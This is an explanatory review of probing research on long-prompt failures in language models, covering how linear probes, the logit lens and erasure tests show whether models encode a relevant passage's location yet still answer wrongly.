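# Language models that encode where the relevant passage is yet answer wrongly: the probing evidence

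## How a language model processes a long prompt and how probes read its internal states

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by predicting the next word from everything in its prompt. In many practical uses, the prompt contains long material, such as search results or a contract, followed by a question whose answer lies in one short stretch of it, the target passage. When the model answers wrongly, it may never have singled out the target passage. It may also have singled out the passage and had the needed information in its internal states but still produced the wrong output, which is called a readout failure. Researchers can't tell these two errors apart from the output alone, so they record the network's internal numbers while it processes the prompt. They then train simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from those numbers where the target passage lies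 or what the correct answer is.

### From the prompt to the first word of the answer

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which started this line of research, gives a model prompts with many passages to search. For example, one prompt opens with an instruction to answer from the search results below, lists numbered passages from Wikipedia, and ends with the question "who got the first nobel prize in physics" and the word "Answer:". One passage, from a list of Nobel laureates, names Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. The others cover related topics but do not contain the answer.

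The model's software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With twenty passages, the prompt is about 2,900 tokens long. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, a small open model common in these experiments, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state.

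Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts: a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, write the update in a form that comes to this, leaving out some rescaling steps:

new h = h + attention(h) + MLP(h + attention(h))

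Here h is the hidden state. Both parts add to h rather than replacing it, so the hidden states form a running total, called the residual stream. This description draws heavily on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). What an early layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it.

Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one token to another. For each token, a head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. It transforms a copy of each of those tokens' vectors, mixes the copies in proportion to the weights, and adds the mixture to the vector of the token it is updating. One pair of matrices determines the weights and a separate pair determines what the head copies, so a head may put most of its weight on the right passage and still copy something that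 does not help with the answer.

The MLP blocks work on each token separately. They expand the vector, apply a non-linear function and add the result back to the stream. Researchers often describe them as a memory in which certain input patterns trigger associated content, including facts from training. A model can thus answer the Nobel question without any documents, which complicates the measurement later on.

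The model computes each token's hidden states from only that token and the tokens before it. In the example, the question comes last, so it cannot affect the hidden states of the Röntgen passage, and nothing yet marks that passage as relevant. The model can begin searching for it only at the question's tokens.

At the last token of the prompt, the model multiplies the final hidden state by an output matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The most probable token becomes the start of the answer, and the software appends it to the prompt and repeats the procedure. Information from the target passage can affect the answer's first token only if it has reached the final hidden state of the prompt's last token, so many probing experiments examine that token's hidden states.

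### "Lost in the middle"

Liu and colleagues built two tasks to test whether models use all parts of a long prompt equally well. In one, multi-document question answering, the prompt contained a real Google search query and 10, 20 or 30 passages, exactly one of which contained the annotated answer. A retrieval system supplied the other passages, picking those that looked most relevant to the query but did not contain that answer. The researchers varied the position of the answer passage and counted a response as correct if it included any accepted answer.

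Key-value retrieval is an even simpler task. The prompt lists 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model has to return the value that belongs to a given key. World knowledge and skill at reading prose don't help, because the model only has to match the key exactly and copy its value.

Accuracy in the document task followed a U-shaped curve. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the target passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no documents, it answered 56.1% correctly, slightly more than when the target passage came tenth. Given only the target passage, it answered 88.3% correctly. Several models also did worse on key-value retrieval when the relevant pair was in the middle, although Claude-1.3 was close to perfect.

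When the researchers put the query before the data as well as after it, a long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo retrieved every value from lists of 300 key-value pairs. With the query only after the data, its accuracy had fallen as low as 45.6%. This improvement would be expected if the errors came from processing the pairs before the key appeared. But the same change made little difference to the curve for documents, so processing order cannot fully explain the errors.

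Those results came from 2023 models. On similar tests, the gap between positions has since shrunk to a few points in the largest models, but it remains large in small models and on some harder tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, reran the 20-document design in English and found a gap of 2.1 points between the best and worst positions for GPT-5.2, against 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. They chose distractors at random, which makes the target passage easier to spot, so part of the improvement may come from the test. With harder distractors, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, found that the older Vicuna-7B fell from 62.8% to 51.3% as the target passage moved from first to fifteenth place. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a mathematics problem among similar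 unanswered ones. Four recent flagship models scored 16 to 56 points lower when the problem was in the middle than when it was at the end, though three of the four lost little when the surrounding problems came with worked solutions. Most probing is done on small open models because it requires access to internal states, and the older curve is still easy to find in those models.

The curve shows that accuracy is lower in the middle, but not why. The model may fail to find the passage, or it may find the passage and fail to use it. Accuracy can't distinguish the two because it measures only the final answer. The content of the wrong answers doesn't distinguish them either. In an earlier set of five models from the mathematics experiment, 76% of the errors on problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. A model would make such errors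 if it selected the wrong problem, or if it selected the right one but a number from a neighbouring problem still affected its answer.

### Linear probes and the level of chance

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the standard tool for looking further, at the time for networks that classify images. They compared probes to thermometers, because a probe takes a reading at some point in the network and leaves the network as it was. A linear probe is the formula

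p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is a hidden state, W is a matrix with one row for each possible label, and b holds one extra number per label. Each row of W gives a weighted sum of the numbers in h, and adding the matching entry of b yields a score for that label. The softmax function raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts W and b until the probe assigns high probability to the correct labels. The language model itself does not change.

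Suppose the target passage can be in any of 11 positions, as in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the first probing study of this question. If the hidden state contains no information about the position that the probe can use, the probe can do no better than give all 11 positions the same score. Each then gets a probability of 1/11, or about 9%, which is the chance level. If instead the row for position 4 gives a score of 3 and the other ten rows give 0, position 4 gets e³/(e³ + 10), or about 67%, and each of the others gets about 3%. Over 1,100 new prompts, with 100 for each position, guessing would get about 100 right. If a probe gets 900 right, its probing accuracy is 82%, and the researcher concludes that the hidden states contain a location signal, meaning information about where in the prompt the target passage is.

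The 9% figure holds only if all positions are equally common. If the target passage came first in half the prompts, a probe could score 50% by answering "first" every time, without using the hidden state.

Probing accuracy also has to be measured on prompts that were not used to train the probe. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state and 11 labels, W has 45,056 adjustable entries, enough to memorise accidental features of a small training set. Alain and Bengio warned that measurements from a probe that overfits in this way are meaningless. In long-prompt experiments, the safest split also uses different documents for training and testing, so that repeated passages cannot inflate the accuracy.

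The model's generation accuracy has a different baseline from probing accuracy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the Nobel-style questions correctly with no documents, whereas a random identifier is almost impossible to guess. A probing accuracy of 60% therefore does not mean the same thing as a generation accuracy of 60%. The gap between the two averages also does not show how the probe did on error trials, the prompts that the model answered wrongly.

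The probe is deliberately simple because the full prompt already determines where the target passage is. A powerful enough classifier could work out the location for itself, so its success would reveal little about the language model. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same image file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. Similarly, later layers of a network cannot add information about the input, but they can rearrange it so that a weighted sum is enough to extract it. A linear probe measures how far that rearrangement has gone.

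A linear probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to what a network has learned. In an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across layers with random weights. A probe may also read a signal that the rest of the model does not use.

### AUC, the logit lens and activation patching

Some probes predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the model's answer will be correct. If one outcome is much more common than the other, accuracy is misleading, so researchers report the AUC (also written AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and three negative cases score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the positive case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83.

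The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer to show which token the model would predict if the computation ended there. The survey by Zhang and colleagues notes that the result is an approximation, because a middle layer may represent a word in a form that the output matrix does not decode.

Activation patching tests cause and effect by copying an internal activation from one run of the model into another and checking whether the output changes. In 2022, Meng and colleagues gave a model a sentence about which city the Space Needle is in and added noise to the landmark's name so that the model no longer gave "Seattle" a high probability. They then restored hidden states from the undisturbed run one at a time. If restoring a state made "Seattle" probable again, that state had carried the fact. Testing each state requires another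 run of the model, so researchers often use probes to narrow down the candidates and patch only those.

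## Decoding the position of the relevant document: the 2024 Johns Hopkins experiment

Lu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University were the first to train probes on this kind of failure. They posted their study in June 2024 and published a revised version at EMNLP that November. (The proceedings list Muhan Gao first, so the paper also appears as Gao et al.) They reported that three small open models often encode the location of the target passage on prompts that the models answer wrongly, and they called the effect "know but don't tell". Their results strongly support this claim for lists of random key-value pairs, but support only a much weaker version of it for documents.

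### The prompts and the probes

The researchers used both tasks that Liu and colleagues had designed, with 100 key-value pairs or 30 documents in the main prompts. They tested the instruction-following versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. A key-value prompt ends with the key and the words "Corresponding value:", and a document prompt, like the Nobel Prize example, ends with "Answer:".

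The researchers placed the target at one of 11 positions in each prompt. These were 1, 10, 20, ..., 100 in the key-value lists and 1, 3, 6, ..., 30 among the documents. In each of 10,000 rounds, they built one prompt for every position, which made 110,000 prompts per task. All positions were therefore equally common, and a question's topic did not help predict the position. The researchers also shuffled the distractors, because in Liu and colleagues' main prompts these ran from most to least relevant, so a highly relevant passage far down the list would have stood out.

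For every prompt, Lu and colleagues recorded the last token's hidden state after each layer. They trained a separate linear probe on each layer to predict which of the 11 positions held the target. Training minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives the correct position. This loss is log 11, or about 2.4, for a probe that spreads its probability evenly, and about 0.4 for one that gives the correct position 67%, as in the earlier worked example. The test prompts shared no documents or pairs with the training prompts.

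The researchers trained each probe ten times from different random starting values and reported the mean and the spread. The spread measures only how much the result depends on the starting values, which should matter little because a linear probe's loss has no separate local minima. It does not measure how much the result would change with a different set of questions.

The key-value task is the cleaner of the two tests. All the pairs look alike, so the model can identify the target only by comparing the key at the end of the prompt with the keys in the list. A probe that finds the position must be using a result of that comparison. In the document task, the target is a Wikipedia paragraph chosen by human annotators, whereas the distractors are chunks of at most 100 tokens from a retrieval system. If the two kinds of text differ in length or format, the model could pick out the target without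 relating it to the question. Replacing the question with an unrelated one, while keeping the documents, would test this. The location signal should disappear if it depends on the question.

### Near-perfect decoding for key-value pairs, a smaller success for documents

On key-value pairs, the probe at the best layer identified the target position almost perfectly, wherever the target was. The models' answers were less accurate, and the gap was large in Mistral and Gemma. Lu and colleagues write that decoding succeeds even when a model returns a wrong value or responds that the prompt does not contain the key.

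On documents, the best layer's probing accuracy was also higher than generation accuracy at all 11 positions, but it was no longer near-perfect at every position. In Mistral, probing and generation accuracy both followed a U-shaped curve, with lower accuracy when the target document was in the middle. In Gemma, generation accuracy was low at every position, while probing accuracy was high and again U-shaped.

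The probing curve dips for documents in the middle of the prompt, where the models also answer worse. Some "lost in the middle" errors may therefore begin with a failure to single out the relevant document, before any readout failure can occur. If the models located every document equally well and only failed to use some of them, the probing curve would be flat.

The experiment used models from 2023 and 2024. On English documents, Li and colleagues measured a gap of only 3.5 points between the best and worst positions for Qwen3-8B, a newer model of about the same size. A repeat of the experiment on current models would need harder prompts to produce as many position-related errors.

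### What the averages imply about wrong answers

A readout failure occurs on a single prompt, but the published curves show averages over all prompts at a position. A probe could in principle succeed mainly on the prompts that the model answers correctly and fail on the rest.

The averages still set a limit on how far this can go. Let p be the probing accuracy and e the model's error rate on the same prompts. The model answers a share 1 − e of the prompts correctly. Even if the probe is right on every one of those, that uses up only 1 − e of its successes. The remaining p − (1 − e), or p + e − 1, must fall on error trials. Dividing by the share of error trials gives

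share of error trials on which the probe is right ≥ (p + e − 1) / e

If the result is negative, the lower limit from the averages is zero. The formula can also be written as 1 − (1 − p)/e, which is often easier to use. The lower limit is high when the probe misses far fewer prompts than the model does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.99 and e is 0.30. Out of 1,000 prompts, the model gets 300 wrong and the probe misses 10. Even if all 10 misses fall among the model's 300 errors, the probe is right on 290 of them, or 97%. Now suppose p is 0.70 and e is 0.40. The model gets 400 wrong and the probe misses 300. If all 300 misses fall among the model's 400 errors, the probe is right on only 100 of them, or 25%. The table adds a third invented case.

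| Probing accuracy p | Error rate e | Guaranteed share of errors with correct decoding | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 97% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 25% | 100% |

In the key-value task, probing accuracy is close to 1, so when a model makes many errors, the probe must be right on nearly all of them. The result is therefore strongest for Mistral and Gemma, which had the large gaps. When a model makes few errors, high probing accuracy is weaker evidence, because the probe's few misses could fall on a large share of those errors.

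For documents, the guarantee is weaker. The quantity p + e − 1 is the vertical distance between the probing curve and the generation curve. Lu and colleagues report that the probing curve is higher at every position, so every position has some prompts with a correctly decoded location and a wrong answer. The gap is the smallest possible share of such prompts, but it doesn't show whether they are a small part of the errors or nearly all of them. In the invented case with p = 0.70, they could be anywhere from 25% to 100% of the errors.

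The direct check is to score the probe only on trials where the model answered wrongly. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes this check for a probe that predicts the correct value rather than its position. In one setting, the last-layer probe was right on 73.9% of those trials.

### An 11-way choice against a written answer

Another weakness of comparing the two curves is that the probe has the easier task. Choosing among 11 equally likely positions takes log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits of information. The correct answer to a key-value prompt is a 128-bit identifier, which the model has to write out token by token without an error. Suppose, for illustration, that an identifier took 20 tokens and the model copied each one correctly 99% of the time. It would then get only 82% of identifiers completely right, even if it found the correct pair every time. These errors are readout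 failures in a sense, but they happen in copying and have little to do with the pair's position in the prompt.

The probe also needs only an approximate position, because the tested positions in the key-value list are nine or ten pairs apart. It can score perfectly if the hidden state indicates "somewhere around the fiftieth pair", but the model has to return the value of the fiftieth pair and not the forty-ninth.

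An intervention experiment suggests that position signals can be this imprecise. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asked what one of the people loves. They then replaced the last token's hidden state with the one from a run on a different list. If the copied state carries the position of the requested clause, the model should now give the item at that position in the original list. With 20 clauses, this happened reliably for positions near the beginning and end. In the middle, the copied position exactly determined only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from nearby clauses. A probe that chooses among widely spaced positions would still score well on such a signal, even though the model would sometimes give the item from a neighbouring clause. Training the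 probe on all 100 positions would show whether the signal in the key-value lists is also imprecise.

The document task raises a different problem, because models make mistakes even when there is nothing to search for. When Liu and colleagues gave their six models only the target passage, accuracy ranged from 76% to 89%. A probe that always found the target would score 11 to 24 points higher than such models even if long prompts caused no additional errors. Knowledge from training can make the gap look smaller, because a model can answer correctly without locating the passage. With no documents, the same models answered 31% to 56% of the questions correctly. A fairer comparison would use only questions that a model gets right with the target passage alone and wrong with no passage.

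Taking the best layer for each position also favours the probe. The plotted accuracy for position 15 is the share of prompts with the target at 15 for which the probe predicted 15. It ignores how often the probe predicted 15 when the target was elsewhere, so a probe that always predicted 15 would score 100% there and 0% at every other position. Choosing a separate layer for each position can therefore select layers where the probe happens to favour that position. This hardly matters for key-value pairs, since a single layer is close to perfect for all the plotted positions, but it could raise the curve somewhat for middle documents.

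Lu and colleagues acknowledge part of this mismatch in their limitations. They describe encoding a document's location and being able to cite from it as "distinct but connected", and note that a model might encode the location and still fail to use the content to answer accurately. They add that their comparison does not fully capture how attention interacts with output generation.

### How the location signal changes from layer to layer

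Each layer has its own probe, so the results also show where in the network the location signal appears. In the key-value task, Llama-3-8B's probing accuracy rises steadily and is perfect by about layer 13 of 32. In all three models, targets in the middle of the list take more layers to locate than targets at either end. Lu and colleagues noted in the first version of the paper that the probe for Gemma finds targets at the ends after about 5 layers and targets in the middle after about 15.

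Some rise in probing accuracy is inevitable, because attention has to bring the information to the last token. A head that puts its weight on the matching pair copies part of that pair's hidden state, which may include traces of its place in the prompt. Later layers might use this location signal as a pointer, or it might be a by-product of attention that they do not use. Probing accuracy would be the same in both cases.

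With documents, the pattern depends more on the target's position. When the target document comes first, probing accuracy is nearly perfect from the early layers onwards. Accuracy takes more layers to rise when the target is in the middle or at the end. For a target at the end, it eventually becomes nearly perfect too, but for a target in the middle, it peaks and then falls in the later layers. In Gemma, accuracy for middle documents also drops suddenly at one point and recovers soon afterwards.

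The early success for the first document calls for some caution, because a probe that had little information and tended to choose "first" would also score high on prompts with the target in first place. A table of which positions the probe confuses would show whether this happened. The late fall for middle documents is harder to explain this way, but the same table would show whether the probe's wrong choices are neighbouring documents or are scattered across the prompt.

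Lu and colleagues also looked at the hidden states without training a probe. They took one set of 30 documents, moved the target through the 11 positions and recorded Llama-3-8B's last-token states. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to draw the 11 states of each layer as points on a plane. The points are tangled in the early layers. In the middle layers they form a path that follows the order of the target's positions, and in the last layers the order fades. The average distance between neighbouring points on the path,

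d = (d₁₂ + d₂₃ + … + d₁₀,₁₁) / 10,

where d₁₂ is the distance between the points for the first and second positions and so on, grows until about layer 20 or 21 and then shrinks. Lu and colleagues' plot covers values from roughly 50 to 75, so the distance grows by about half at most. Most positions reach their highest probing accuracy nearby, around layer 18.

The plot supports the probing result because it uses no labels. But a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the 4,096 dimensions. If the location information shifted into directions along which the states vary less, the points in the plot would move closer together even though a probe could still separate them.

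### The answer token under the logit lens

The researchers then applied the logit lens to 1,000 of the 30-document prompts to see when the answer itself becomes visible, recording the probability of the correct answer's first token at each layer. Up to layer 20, the curves for all 11 target positions are almost identical and rise very little. At layer 20, the curve for a target at the end of the prompt jumps, and the others soon diverge as well. All the curves peak at layer 31, and the peak is higher when the target document comes later in the prompt. In the last layer, the curve for the final position drops from the highest to the lowest.

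The timing fits a handover from locating the passage to producing the answer, with location most visible around layers 18 to 21 and the answer token beginning to emerge at layer 20. But the heights of the curves are hard to interpret. The vertical scale ends at 0.000125, or about one chance in 8,000. That is some 16 times what each token would get if Llama-3-8B spread its probability evenly over its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, but far below what one would expect of a model that often answers correctly. One possible reason is that the model starts its reply with another word, such as "According". Another is that the calculation may have left out the rescaling that the model performs before multiplying the hidden state by the output matrix, which would flatten the probabilities. Lu and colleagues describe the multiplication and the softmax that follows, but do not mention the rescaling.

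The peaks also rise steadily from the first position to the last, whereas answer accuracy on tasks like this one is typically U-shaped.

The flat stretch before layer 20 is weak evidence that the answer is absent there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the logit lens with another way of reading hidden states in two 32-billion-parameter models. The other method ranked the model's eventual next token first about 20% of the time from layer 1 onwards, while the logit lens found almost nothing until the final phase. So in Llama-3-8B too, the answer may be present some layers before the curves rise.

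### Whether the late fall is a loss

The fall in probing accuracy for middle documents has two possible explanations. The later layers may damage the location signal before the model has used it, which would lead to wrong answers. Or the model may have already used the location to fetch the answer and no longer need it, in which case the fall is a normal step in producing any answer. In the first version of the paper, Lu and colleagues favoured the second explanation, writing that the model is "shifting from locating documents to generating language output". The revised version omits this sentence.

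The design of the experiment makes a fall in probe accuracy likely even on prompts that the model answers correctly. The last hidden state needs to determine only the next token. In the Nobel Prize example, that is the beginning of "Wilhelm", whether the passage is third or thirtieth. Each question appears equally often with the target at every position, so a state that contained only the answer would carry no information about position. A probe trained on such states would perform at chance, about 9%.

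Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed such a change directly. Up to a certain layer, the state they copied acted as a pointer, which the model used to look up an answer in the list it was reading. To check this, they left "cod", the answer in the other list, out of the list the model was reading. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the state at the pointer stage, but it did when they copied it one layer later, so by then the state contained the answer itself. They found the same switch from pointer to answer in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and in each model it occurred at the same layer regardless of the task.

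Other work suggests that the pattern is general. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They proposed that models process text in four overlapping stages. In the second stage, the model builds up features that probes can read but makes little progress towards predicting the next word. From about the middle of the network, it turns these features into predictions, and at the end it removes obsolete features. The location of a passage would be one of those features. Similarly, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that a word's identity becomes harder to decode in later layers, while its grammatical form, which limits what can come next, remains easy to decode.

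If the location gives way to content, a probe for content should do better in the layers where the probe for location does worse. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, found this rise in Llama 2 models. For each of 50 facts, they had ChatGPT write 100 passages that supported the fact and 100 that supported a false alternative. They showed a model one passage, followed by a fixed question, and trained a linear probe on the question's tokens to tell which version the model had read. Instead of accuracy they used the measure

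information = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label without the hidden state, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty left after a linear probe reads the state R. With two equally common labels, H(Y) is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 99% extracts about 0.99 bits, while one that always gives it 60% extracts about 0.26 bits. Both probes are 100% accurate. By this measure, the content of the passage became more readable towards the upper layers, though it declined slightly in the last few layers of the largest model. The measure would also suit the key-value task, where accuracy reaches its ceiling at layer 13 and can't show whether the signal grows or weakens after that.

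The evidence for re-encoding comes from different models and much shorter prompts, and one detail of the document results does not fit it well. Accuracy stays near-perfect for the first and last documents, but it should fall for every position if later layers simply cleared away used locations. This may be because some positions are easier to separate to begin with. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained their own position probe and found that the first and last clauses were easy to separate, while those in the middle overlapped, especially in longer lists. If later layers weakened all locations equally, the middle ones would become confusable first.

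The distractors may also damage the signal itself. When Ju and colleagues added irrelevant text to the prompt, the content signal in the largest Llama 2 model weakened markedly in the intermediate layers. They concluded that the model stores the new text in directions that overlap with those of the earlier passage, so the two interfere. A prompt with 29 distractors could easily cause such interference. However, Gemma's short dip shows that a drop at the last token can be temporary. The hidden states of earlier tokens still contain the passage, and attention in the next layer can copy from them again.

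Separate curves for correct and wrong answers would help to decide between the explanations. If probe accuracy falls equally in both groups, the fall is part of normal processing and can't explain the errors. If it falls mainly on error trials, and no signal for the correct answer replaces it, loss of the position information becomes the more likely explanation. Lu and colleagues recorded enough data for this comparison but published only curves that pool all prompts.

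### Earlier peaks and more accurate answers

In their last main experiment, Lu and colleagues tested whether the layer at which probing accuracy peaks is related to how accurately the model answers. They added prompts with 35, 40, 45 and 50 documents, and compared the peak layer with generation accuracy for every position at which probing accuracy exceeded 60%. Generation accuracy tended to be lower when the peak came in a later layer, and the slope of the fitted line differed significantly from zero (p < 0.00005). They concluded that the earlier a model identifies the target document, the more likely it is to answer correctly.

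Five prompt lengths with 11 positions each give at most 55 points. With that many points, such a small p-value requires a correlation of about −0.52 or stronger, so differences in the peak layer would account for at least a quarter of the variation in generation accuracy. However, the test treats the points as independent, although they come from the same 11 relative positions and the same pool of questions, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

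The paper's conclusion has a plausible mechanism. If a model fetches content at a fixed layer, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found for their lists, a location that becomes clear only after that layer comes too late to be used. This could explain some errors with documents, but not the errors on key-value pairs in Llama-3-8B, where the location is perfectly decodable by layer 13 and more than half of the network remains.

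Position in the prompt could also produce the correlation by itself. When the target document is at the beginning, the location signal peaks early and the model tends to answer correctly, while for a document in the middle the signal peaks late and the model tends to answer wrongly. In an invented example, the signal peaks at layer 8 with 70% of answers correct for the first position, and at layer 20 with 46% correct for a middle position. Accuracy then falls by two percentage points per layer, even if the timing of the peak has no influence on the answer. Weaker attention to the middle of a prompt, for example, could delay the signal and separately make the answer worse. Prompt length might also produce the correlation, if longer prompts both delay the peak and lower accuracy.

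Lu and colleagues introduced the 60% threshold to limit the influence of outliers, but it also removes the positions where the location signal is weakest, which are important cases for a theory about locating the target.

Comparing prompts with the same length and the same target position would remove both confounds. The probe gives a probability for the correct position at every layer on every prompt, so researchers could test whether that probability rises earlier when the model answers correctly. Even a clear difference would be only a correlation. To show that the timing or strength of the location signal affects the answer, they would have to change the signal inside the model and see whether the answer changes, which Lu and colleagues did not attempt.

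## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden states, but not that any later layer uses it. This is the main objection to saying that a model "knows" where the passage is, and it applies to Lu and colleagues' work because they never changed the location signal. Researchers who studied how networks represent grammar met the same problem around 2020, and the tests they developed are still standard.

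### Control tasks with random labels

A probe can score well because it has memorised labels from its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk in probes that predicted a word's part of speech from its hidden state in ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and kept it fixed, so "cat" might count as a preposition in every sentence. No rule of grammar predicts such labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They then defined

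selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe's near-perfect score on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn almost any labelling of the words.

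Selectivity is only a rough guide, because control accuracy also depends on the hidden states. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps the probe memorise their random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises control tasks on similar grounds, because the hidden states may still contain information that helps to predict labels assigned at random.

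Lu and colleagues tested their probes on new documents and pairs, so memorisation is a small risk. If each question were labelled with a random position, a probe would score only about 9% on new questions. A perfect location probe would therefore have a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of about 91 points. But even a perfectly selective probe may read a signal that the model does not use.

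### Properties a network encodes without needing them

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can read information that was no help to the model in its training task. They trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For one network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network had trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% by chance.

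Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers started with random vectors instead, the two figures fell to about 63% and 64%. Probes could still decode tense better than chance, and whether the task required tense still made little difference to their accuracy.

In a further test, the network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at a random later place in half the strings. A probe could tell from the network's internal vector whether a string contained a "c", although the letter was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller vectors kept less of this irrelevant information. The largest vectors in the test had 600 numbers, and Llama-3-8B's have 4,096, so a language model has plenty of room for information it doesn't use in its answer.

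### Erasing a property

If a model uses a property, removing it should damage the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this idea to BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed what it had found. For a single direction w of length 1, the removal is

h′ = h − (h · w)w

which leaves a vector with no component along w. A new probe may still find the property along other directions, so they repeated the procedure until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the cleaned vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. Since any deletion can do damage, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

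| Property | Probing accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction before | After erasing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT's predictions depended on part of speech, since erasing that information damaged them far more than removing random dimensions did. The start of a phrase was also easy to decode, but erasing it did no harm. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing as many at random was almost as destructive. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probing accuracy did not correlate with the damage from erasure, though six cases are too few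 to rule out a relationship.

They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and leave the information in place. The same could be true of a passage's location. If erasing it in a late layer changes nothing, the model may already have used it to fetch the answer.

Many studies delete only the single direction that the probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this does not remove the information, because a new probe trained on the altered states matches the original probe's accuracy. Suppose a network stores a fact y twice, as h = (y, y), and the researcher deletes the first copy. If later layers read the first copy, the output gets worse even though the fact is still there. If they read the second, the output stays the same even though it depends on the fact. So neither result shows whether the model depends on the information.

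When Jiang repeated the deletion until linear probes failed, two small pretrained models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their accuracy on a relative scale, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 0.03. In every pretrained model in the study, the probe did best at a different layer from the one where deletion did the most damage. Lu and colleagues compared answer accuracy with the layer where probing accuracy peaks, but that layer may therefore not be the one that matters for the answer.

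### Decoding the next candidate instead of the final answer

A probe may also detect something other than what its name suggests. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Other researchers had decoded the final answer partway through such reasoning and concluded that the model had already decided. But a model that weighs several candidates writes their names while reasoning, and just before each name, the hidden state must contain the information needed to write it.

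To separate the two signals, Han and colleagues used synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers, which Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the time. They took the hidden state of the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, using only correctly solved puzzles in which it had not yet named the right one. On these 353 states they trained two probes of the same design, one to predict the candidate about to appear and one to predict the final answer. Each probe gives candidate k the score

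s = (Ux) · (Va)

where x is the hidden state, a is the model's own vector for that candidate, and the matrices U and V reduce each vector to four numbers. This keeps the probe simple.

| Layer | Next candidate mentioned (chance 23.4%) | Final answer (chance 18.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20.4% | 17.3% |
| 20 | 90.6% | 21.2% |
| 24 | 94.6% | 19.6% |
| 28 | 96.6% | 20.4% |

From layer 20 on, the probe can decode the next mention almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the final answer stays close to chance. The final answer becomes decodable only just before the model writes it. The probe got 18.2% right sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before.

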